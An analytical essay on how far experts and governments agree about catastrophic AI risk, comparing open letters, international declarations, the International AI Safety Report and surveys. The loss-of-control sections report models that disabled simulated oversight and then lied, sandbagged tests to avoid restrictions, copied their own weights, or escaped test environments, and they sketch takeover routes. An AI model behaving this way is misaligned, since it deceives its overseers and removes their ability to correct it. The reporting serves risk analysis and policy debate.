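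*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), at least seven of whose 25 authors signed the extinction statement, describes several routes. In one, which resembles the route Soares fears, a system learns goals that nobody intended, much as the coin-collecting agent did. It might then gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, until people can no longer intervene.

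Another route that Bengio and colleagues describe resembles Kulveit and colleagues' gradual loss of power. Companies, governments and armies cut back on human checks of AI decisions because rivals that have done so are pulling ahead. A developer who solved the problem of unintended goals might still leave this danger in place. Bengio and colleagues also mention large-scale crime and terrorism, which an AI system could enable while doing exactly what its user wants.

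Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, divides the subject differently. The Center's press release for the extinction statement quotes him listing malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as "immediate risks", and then turning to the separate possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence. For Bengio and colleagues, a gradual handover of power can itself be part of the path to extinction. This may only reflect how a quotation for journalists groups its topics, but it shows that the shared sentence doesn't settle even how its organiser and two of its most famous signatories divide up the dangers.

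### What a signature can show

A signature, if genuine, shows that a person was willing to put their name to certain words on a certain date. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. The pause letter leaked onto social media before its organisers were ready, and some people maliciously added false names. Nine days after publication, the Future of Life Institute could vouch for the names at the top of the list.

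Hardly any signatories helped write the pause letter. Staff at the institute wrote it in consultation with a few experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations. The others first heard of it when someone asked them to sign. The organisers also told people who dismissed human-level AI as hype that they could still sign, because malicious actors could already misuse existing systems. This was sensible campaigning, but it means that a signature isn't evidence that the signatory expects human-level AI.

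Signing the pause letter or the extinction statement doesn't show how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, because people with very different estimates could honestly sign either text. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, signed the pause letter. So did Bengio, who said in the same year that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome, according to Scher and colleagues. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement, at between 10 and 25%.

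A list of signatories also doesn't show what everyone else thinks. Field's survey had a very low response rate, but he could report it because he knew he had written to 1,090 people. Organisers of open letters don't usually publish how many people they approached, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, worried about their employer or never opened the email. The Center for AI Safety noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk at effectively zero, so disagreement probably explains his absence. There is no such evidence for most of the others who didn't sign. The size of a list can also mislead. The superintelligence statement's total includes 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and it counts members of the public alongside Nobel laureates.

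Signatories don't always act as their statements would suggest. Elon Musk signed the letter asking every lab to pause, and he now leads one of the companies racing towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report his explanation that the race would happen without him. They see a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that everybody slowed down but gains nothing by slowing down alone. The extinction statement contains no promises, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed it, haven't broken one by continuing to build more powerful systems.

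Signatures are still good evidence against the claim that only people who know nothing about AI worry about extinction. A few signatories like Hinton and Bengio are enough to refute it, and thousands more add little.

### Citing a statement for more than it contains

Researchers often cite the extinction statement when discussing loss of control, although the word "control" doesn't appear in it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that several hundred researchers signed the statement "without explicitly referring to loss of control". The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drops this caveat and says that loss of control was "among the concerns" that led people to sign. That is very probably true of some signatories, including Bengio, who chaired both reports, but one would have to ask the signatories to find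 out how many it applies to.

Other writers use the statement as a measure of opinion about a particular mechanism, the loss of human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites it, along with a survey, for the view that this could lead to human extinction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites it in a passage on assessing loss of control, though the same passage says that experts don't agree on how likely that is.

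Scher and colleagues go further in a November 2025 paper that proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require inspections of AI chips. To support it, they write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI could well lead to catastrophe and that people should do something about it. Misaligned AI means systems whose goals differ from what people intend, so this is a claim about agreement on a mechanism.

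*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is the main source Scher and colleagues cite for a broad consensus that misalignment is a serious threat. The article describes misaligned AI in some detail, but it establishes the agreement of 25 people. The abstract of the authors' own version mentions a lack of consensus on "how exactly such risk arise, and how to manage them". Scher and colleagues cite the version published in *Science*, whose abstract, as it appears on the website of the research organisation RAND, mentions only the disagreement about how to manage the risks. A reader of the journal could therefore have missed the disagreement about how they arise. That disagreement is odd to find in the main source for a broad consensus, but it doesn't flatly contradict Scher and colleagues, since people can agree that misalignment is a serious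 threat and disagree on exactly how it would do harm.

The rest of their evidence concerns catastrophe in general. They quote the extinction statement, which names no mechanism, and probabilities from Bengio and Amodei, which, as quoted, are for unspecified catastrophes. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The wording they quote doesn't specify a cause, and 38% is a minority in any case. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but the quotation doesn't specify whether it would escape its makers' control or obey the wrong people.

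The evidence supports the more modest claim that many leading researchers and company heads think AI could cause a catastrophe and that some of them fear misaligned AI in particular. Scher and colleagues kept the original sentence when the paper appeared in a 2026 conference's proceedings.

Scher and colleagues' case for a treaty doesn't depend on their sentence about expert consensus. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, which could justify a halt whether or not most experts share their fears. They also point out that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support it too.

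## What declarations and research agendas agree on

People who draft a text together can object to a sentence and get it changed, which most signatories of an open letter can't do. A jointly drafted text is therefore better evidence of what the group agrees on. It may also be vaguer, since the group has to reword or drop anything that an important member won't accept.

### What 28 governments could accept

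In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government, which hosted the summit, said in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that the declaration recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models but gives no probability. The words "deliberate or unintentional" can cover both misuse and loss of control. The participating governments called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks, but they had just said it was urgent to address fairness, privacy and bias too, so their claim about priority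 is weak.

Their most specific causal claim is that problems of misuse and control arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the models hard to predict. This explains why people might fail to foresee a disaster, but not how it would happen.

The declaration's most specific remedy is a promise to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI. The governments also encouraged developers to be open about how they test for dangerous capabilities. On the risks themselves, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration, and each allows a government to decide that an action isn't appropriate.

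### Five statements from a few dozen scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much smaller. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell founded them in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Scientists and governance experts from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a statement. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, between 19 and 32 people signed each of the first four statements, and six signed all four.

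In the first statement, from October 2023, the signatories mentioned all three common mechanisms: terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, systems that escape human control, and even well-behaved systems that "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They wrote that, "taken together", these meant AI may pose an existential risk, according to an excerpt in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Someone who took only one of the three seriously could still accept that conclusion.

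IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines that its signatories proposed in Beijing in March of that year. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about any of these. The statement doesn't explain how these hazards would lead to catastrophe, but its remedies are much more specific. Governments would register large training runs, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. The signatories also put a figure on the priority safety should have, proposing that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

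The Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), also covers remedies in more detail than the danger. Before deploying a model above certain capability thresholds, a developer would have to present a quantitative argument that could convince the scientific community of its safety. For such models, states could also require independent experts to approve that argument before any further training. The statement describes the danger in one sentence, in which loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, noted that the signatories said a lot about remedies but were rather vague about how the risks would arise.

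The next two statements are stronger on mechanism. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group focused on deception and cited evidence that some existing systems have the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. Ability and tendency are two of the three conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, and only the other condition, deployment, is missing.

The London meeting of April 2026 was about attacks that people carry out with AI. Participants drafted and signed the declaration over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university reprints the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories say AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, and do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks.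 They say anyone with access to the systems gains those skills, while hospitals, water supplies and power grids remain poorly defended. They also predict that groups with minimal capacity will have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and consensus statements rarely include claims that could turn out false by a known date.

Their account of biological attacks has more gaps. They explain that defences might fail because people routinely bypass the safeguards on AI models and few places screen orders for synthetic DNA thoroughly. But they report only that AI had helped non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work by mid-2025, which is far less than producing a weapon.

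The London remedies match these mechanisms. Governments and developers would set thresholds for cyber capabilities that trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. DNA screening would become mandatory. Most of these remedies address only misuse.

The IDAIS statements from Shanghai and London go into more depth partly because each covers one subject. Participants in London didn't have to decide whether a cyberattack or a deceptive AI system was the greater danger, and the two statements together don't settle that question.

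### A consensus about what to study

The Singapore Consensus has many more contributors and a narrower aim, which is to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Singapore brought researchers together for this in April 2025 and held a second meeting in May 2026. The updated text comes from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from several governments. A draft based on existing reports went to a steering committee of 14 and to all participants, and then through several rounds of revision (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). Contributors took part as individuals, and those who commented on a draft don't necessarily endorse every line of the result.

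The contributors accept that catastrophe is possible and write that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". In their most specific causal claim, they report that scientists broadly expect cyberattack skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, to spread, in some cases through freely downloadable models with ineffective safeguards, and to cause disruption within months. On loss of control, they note that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

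Nearly all the remedies are things to find out or build, such as ways to make a downloadable model forget dangerous knowledge that retraining can't easily restore. Policy research is out of scope, and Casper and Mindermann call the document "not a policy document", though its opening section sorts the research by policy area. The contributors want stronger incentives for companies to adopt safe practices but don't say which law would provide them.

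The 2026 edition adds a fourth area of research, societal resilience, to the original three (risk assessment, development and control). Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures and attacks. The contributors added it because recent incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough. It's a broad remedy, since a country that can patch its software quickly is better off whoever or whatever is attacking it.

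### Two papers by smaller groups

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and 23 others describe several routes to catastrophe, covering loss of control in the most detail. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, the same share as in the Beijing statement, which Bengio and Hinton also signed. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of very capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.

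*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines in more detail how automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, which would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't endorsed the paper.

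In this feedback loop, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and help build better systems, which then do the research better. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Chan works, only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, but companies can run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

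Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This is measured by *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI researchers' productivity doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The journalist Dong Jing (董静), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

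Those conditions are far from certain, and the authors accept that a shortage of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation or falling returns could prevent the explosion. GovAI calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary. Still, the estimate of *r* is specific enough for a critic to dispute, unlike a sentence such as "AI may pose catastrophic risks".

InfoCom is much less specific about what would happen next. It lists three kinds of danger. New capabilities could arrive faster than society adapts, bringing pandemics or cyberattacks. Automated research could produce systems that permanently escape human control. A small lead could become a decisive advantage for one company or state. Experts who fear different dangers on this list can still agree about the loop, because it would speed up all three.

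The authors base their remedies on the feedback loop of AI doing AI research, rather than on the dangers. They want auditors inside the leading companies and mandatory reports on matters including how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. They also propose a power to stop high-stakes experiments and limits on the speed of progress.

### How drafters write around a disagreement

Agreement in these texts depends largely on the word "may". The governments at Bletchley wrote that "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse", and people with very different estimates of the risk can accept this because "may" and "potential" both hedge the claim. Climate scientists have a stricter practice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ties its standard terms to numerical ranges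 of likelihood and publishes the comments of authors who dissent.

Adverbs can also leave an agreement open to interpretation. The Beijing signatories would forbid an AI system to increase its power "unduly", or to be able to mislead regulators "consistently". Read literally, the second rule allows a system that can mislead regulators occasionally. The rule against self-improvement is also open to interpretation, because it allows improvement with "explicit human approval and assistance". According to GovAI, Anthropic had reported by August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. Signatories could reasonably disagree about whether this breaks the rule.

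Lists let people with different concerns agree on one document. The opening section of the Singapore Consensus covers seven policy areas, among them cyberattacks, child safety, mental health and loss of control, without ranking them. The word "including" lets a group mention a concern without discussing it. The London signatories did this with loss of control, which appears in their second-to-last sentence as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". In Beijing, the red lines were a "non-exhaustive list", so others could be added later.

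Drafters can also leave a question to later work. The Venice signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems wouldn't cross the Beijing red lines, and then added that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". The Singapore contributors defined terms such as "superintelligence" in a glossary that applies only to their report, which avoided a potentially long argument over definitions.

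### Why people who disagree about the danger can want the same research

People with very different estimates of a danger can each have good reason to want the same study, though calls for research are sometimes a way of avoiding a decision.

Suppose a company has built a model that might undermine human oversight. Holding the model back would cost $100 million, and releasing it would cost $1 billion if it turned out to be dangerous. One adviser puts the chance of danger at 60% and wants to hold the model back, because the expected loss from releasing it is $600 million. Another puts the chance at 2% and wants to release it, because the expected loss is only $20 million.

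Suppose that a perfectly reliable test costs $5 million, and that the company would hold the model back only if the model failed. The worried adviser expects the company to lose $65 million with the test ($5 million for the test, plus a 60% chance of losing $100 million) and $100 million without it. The sceptic expects it to lose $7 million with the test and $20 million without it. Both advisers want the test, though they expect different results and would give opposite advice without it.

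With these numbers, the test is worth running for anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 0.6% and 95%. People outside that range, such as LeCun at the low end and Yampolskiy at the high end, would see no point in it, because they think the result is too unlikely to change the decision. A research agenda can therefore appeal to people with a wide range of views but not to the most relaxed or the most alarmed.

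The example assumes that both advisers would believe the result. The Singapore contributors warn that some models can now tell when people are testing them, so a model might behave well only for the test. The worried adviser would then discount a passing result, and the two would still disagree.

An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly could still support much of the safety research agenda for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Casper and Mindermann write that doubts about the reliability of AI agents are holding back their adoption, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund the work. They also compare safety research to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, since rivals lose little by sharing it and a crash harms them all.

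### Do larger groups agree on less?

| Text | Who agreed on it | Possibility and priority | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 governments and the EU | Catastrophe possible; urgent, unranked | Misuse and control problems named | Weak: research and cooperation |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | More than 100 contributors | Major attack possible; research urgent | Partial, mainly for cyberattacks | Specific research, little policy |
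| IDAIS, London, 2026 | Participants in a three-day meeting | Mass casualties possible; immediate action | Several steps for cyber, fewer for biology | Strong: legal thresholds, mandatory DNA screening |
| *Science* article, 2024 | 25 authors | Extreme risks; a third of research budgets | Several routes, one traced in detail | Strong: licensing, power to halt development |
| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 | 22 authors | Explosion possible; urgent for heads of government | Detailed on the loop, thin on the harm | Strong: auditors, mandatory reports, speed limits |

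The table fits the idea that larger groups agree on less. Only the Bletchley Declaration comes close to stopping at possibility and priority. The other four documents contain definite proposals and at least part of a causal account. A declaration with broader support, from 91 countries and international organisations, came out of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as voluntary and concerned with matters such as workforce training, social inclusion and energy, which also fits the idea that larger groups agree on less.

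A declaration's length has little to do with how much it includes about remedies. The Beijing statement has far more on remedies than the Bletchley Declaration, which is about twice as long.

The pattern also doesn't show that group size is what matters. Governments may have to act on what they accept, whereas a professor who calls for a ban on exports from poorly regulated countries doesn't have to enforce it. The difference between Bletchley and the others may therefore reflect what each group would have to do after agreeing. The smaller groups are also self-selected. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* mentions that LeCun did not help write the intelligence explosion paper, and a group of 22 that included him might have written a much shorter one.

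Five texts are too few to settle the matter, and these five aren't independent. Bengio contributed to all of them except the Bletchley Declaration. Bengio, Chan, Mindermann and Dawn Song, four of the 22 people who wrote the intelligence explosion paper, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. In 2025, Bommasani counted the *Science* article among papers that make "inroads towards consensus" within small coalitions. He argued that such papers can't replace an open process that represents the whole field, and he found no such process for AI policy.

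A letter from October 2026 doesn't fit easily with a simple trade-off between breadth and depth, because it combines a specific remedy with many supporters. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and for developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first. The subject is narrow, though, and most of the 400 presumably didn't help to write the letter. LeCun didn't sign. He has argued that recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential danger, but engineering failures would also be a reason to want better containment.

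## What the International AI Safety Report records as agreed and disputed

The drafters of a declaration usually leave out what they can't settle, but a synthesis of research can describe where experts disagree as well as where they agree.

More than 30 writers led by Yoshua Bengio produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, with comments from a panel of experts representing over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It can therefore record that experts think a safeguard works or fails, but not that anyone should adopt it, and the lack of recommendations does not show that the writers disagree about what governments should do.

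The International AI Safety Report states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Its introduction attributes one shared belief to all the contributors, that people need constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI to enjoy its benefits and limit its risks. The rest is the writers' account of the research and of what experts think. Their advisers held very different views, and included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more sceptical than Hinton about catastrophe.

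### Sorting the passages by level

| Level | What the writers state outright | What they describe as disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI already causes some harms, and others could be severe | Whether extreme loss-of-control scenarios are plausible |
| Priority | Nothing: they don't rank the risks | How policymakers should rank them |
| Mechanism | Loss of control has three conditions; AI already helps with several steps of a cyberattack | Which capabilities would be enough; whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
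| Remedy | Several layers of safeguards work better than one | How well companies' safety frameworks work; how far experts can verify what a model will do |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether AI could cause human extinction, a possibility that the short public statements treat as settled. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction, and others think this is implausible. The 2023 statement listed only people who had signed it, but a synthesis has to include the doubters as well. Considering extinction implausible is not quite the same as considering it impossible, though the sceptics who think AI systems will never be capable enough come close to that view.

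On priority, the International AI Safety Report says that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". The January 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the new edition leaves out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The narrower scope is not presented as a ranking. The new edition explains that the evidence on those risks is especially uncertain and that other bodies are assessing the broader ones.

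The advice to layer safeguards is a finding about what works. It does not meet the test for a remedy because it gives an action but no actor or condition. The International AI Safety Report also lists red lines among the available measures, and notes that the literature describes difficulty in agreeing on and enforcing them.

### The three conditions for loss of control

Loss of control has three conditions: capability, a harmful propensity, and deployment where the system can do damage. Capability has the most evidence, nearly all of it from laboratories.

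When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about doing so. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests if they learned that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. When they misbehaved, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require many of these abilities together, over a long period and outside a laboratory. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack them, based on evidence published before December 2025.

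The evidence about harmful tendencies is harder to interpret. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody intended either result, but the International AI Safety Report describes it as unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse. Someone might also direct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they think AI should be free, and nobody knows how many people would want to do this or be able to.

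People decide how AI systems are deployed and what they can access. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. The International AI Safety Report gives no measurements of how much access people will grant, but it predicts that competition will tempt companies to skimp on safeguards that cost time or money.

### How they word the split over likelihood

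The International AI Safety Report says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. These positions may be closer than they sound, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could hold the more worried view. The report doesn't say how many experts are on each side. It cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but these citations don't show how many experts hold each view.

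The International AI Safety Report traces the dispute to disagreements about future capabilities, tendencies and deployment, which correspond to the three conditions. Two experts could therefore accept the same conditions and reach very different probabilities. Suppose one thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will become capable enough, a 50% chance that a capable system would tend to cause harm, and a 50% chance that people would give such a system the access it needs. The probability that all three conditions hold is 20%. Another expert, who agrees about access but puts the other two probabilities at 20% and 10%, gets 1%. Both figures are upper limits on the risk, because people might still stop a system that met all three conditions.

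This is still only a partial agreement on mechanism. Experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough, and at what level. The International AI Safety Report criticises the lack of detailed threat modelling, or working out step by step how a danger could arise. It mostly sets aside the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, apart from some discussion under risks to human autonomy, even though Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, belongs to the report's writing group.

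### Anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration

According to the International AI Safety Report, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of data or energy might slow it, while AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it.

The International AI Safety Report illustrates the range of possible AI progress by 2030 with four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the slowest, AI systems still need a lot of human help and can't reliably learn new skills. In the fastest, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own broad goals when circumstances change. The capabilities needed for loss of control would probably be missing in the slowest scenario and largely present in the fastest, so part of the dispute about loss of control is about which scenario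 to expect. The report finds "little expert consensus" on that.

This range is so wide that it can hardly turn out to be wrong, but an expert who accepts it can't dismiss loss of control on the grounds that AI is about to stall, and can't take rapid progress for granted either. The report adds that the uncertainty makes planning for several scenarios "essential", which is about as close as it comes to a recommendation.

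### Cyberattacks, where people have watched the steps happen

An attacker typically picks a target, finds a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit it, maintains access, and then steals or destroys something. AI has helped with several of these steps outside the laboratory. Criminals can buy ready-made AI hacking tools in underground markets, and groups linked to governments have used AI to analyse known weaknesses and write code. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for the critical decisions. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

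The International AI Safety Report cites "strong evidence" that criminals and states use AI in cyberattacks, but the overall effect is much less certain. By one count, ransomware and other destructive attacks rose by 87%, but AI was probably a secondary cause, and better detection can make attacks seem more frequent than before. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, and it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

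Experts can disagree about the size of the danger while agreeing on many of its steps, which puts them in a better position than they are in with loss of control. But the incidents in the evidence are thefts, intrusions and ransomware, none of them close to a catastrophe, and the steps from such incidents to mass harm still rest on argument.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to the report, AI was not known to have carried out a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Only two months later, the London declaration gave a much graver account of AI's hacking skills, and AI systems have since broken out of their test environments.

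Experts partly agree about the risk from biological weapons. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but some experts argue that most novices would still fail to obtain the materials and equipment or do the laboratory work. Researchers can't test this directly, because having people try to make a weapon could break the law or an international treaty. They instead test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they disagree about how close the resemblance is.

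### Agreeing on what would count as evidence

Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis of evidence. He argues that its writers can point out existing consensus, but that building new consensus is a separate job and too much to add to theirs. His position paper urges the AI conference NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to lead in building scientific consensus on AI policy. He proposes that it set up a permanent working group, hold debates on disputed questions, and survey researchers before and after the conference.

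One objection to seeking consensus on AI risk is that researchers disagree too much to reach it. Bommasani grants that the disagreement is immense. Some experts claim that AI will entirely replace human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus only through sustained effort under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. However, climate scientists could check their theories against a long record of measurements, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Bommasani also acknowledges the criticism that the panel's search for consensus led it to play down extreme outcomes. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a similar process for AI might play down the dangers that most need discussing.

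His other replies are stronger. People who disagree about whether near-term or longer-term risks should come first can still agree that the field needs better ways to measure AI systems. They can also agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. His example is the January 2025 edition's finding of a "high-level consensus" that people should judge how risky more open AI is by its "marginal" risk. This is the added risk from releasing a model for anyone to download, compared with what people could already do with existing models and other technology. Experts still dispute the size of this added risk.

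Suppose that, without a new open model, there is a 1% chance each year of a serious biological attack. One expert thinks releasing the model would raise this to 1.1%, and another thinks 3%. Their estimates of the marginal risk, 0.1 and 2 percentage points, differ twentyfold, but they agree that the increase is the number to estimate. This agreement on a standard of evidence is useful, but it doesn't belong to any of the four levels because it is about how to answer a question rather than the answer itself.

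Researchers can test the standard with an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. Early studies of tasks related to biological weapons found small effects or none, but they had few participants, who may not have been typical, and the models they tested soon went out of date. A more recent study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. That result gives people who doubted the danger because of the early studies a reason to reconsider.

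The standard leaves much open to dispute, including the baseline. If people compare each new model only with the previous one, twenty releases that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk would add two points in total, though no single release would look dangerous. Some companies already describe the risk they will accept in marginal terms, so a company could defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival had released one.

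Experts can also agree on how to measure a risk but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. With the same test results, a company that required proof of danger before adding safeguards could have released the same models without them.

### The UN's scientific panel

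Bommasani wrote before the United Nations formed its own scientific panel on AI, and he added a note that Donald Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize its role. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their role is scientific, not regulatory, according to the United Nations' *AI explained*. Bengio leads both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, so the panel isn't a wholly separate check on the report. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) names his co-chair on the panel as Maria Ressa, who announced the Red Lines call.

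The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the document as "a shared evidence base" for governments. This is a weaker claim than consensus, since governments can share evidence and draw different conclusions from it. The press release attributes a more definite claim to the whole panel, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In February, Bengio's International AI Safety Report had made the milder claim that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations.

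## What surveys and expert panels show at each level

Bengio's writing group reported that experts are split over loss of control but didn't count the people on each side. Researchers can do that with a survey. By asking the same people questions at each level, they can also see whether those who think a catastrophe is possible agree about how urgent it is, how it would happen and what to do.

Three surveys cover more than one level. Field asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He took the statements from interviews in which AI experts responded to arguments about existential risk. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The largest survey is the fourth in a series that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has run since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives its main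 results. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, before any of this year's models or incidents.

### How likely, and how bad?

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The English wording appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to AI models. The researchers' median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and their average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

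The doubling of the median may exaggerate how much opinion has changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. If two more people in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median in the pool would have been below 10% too.

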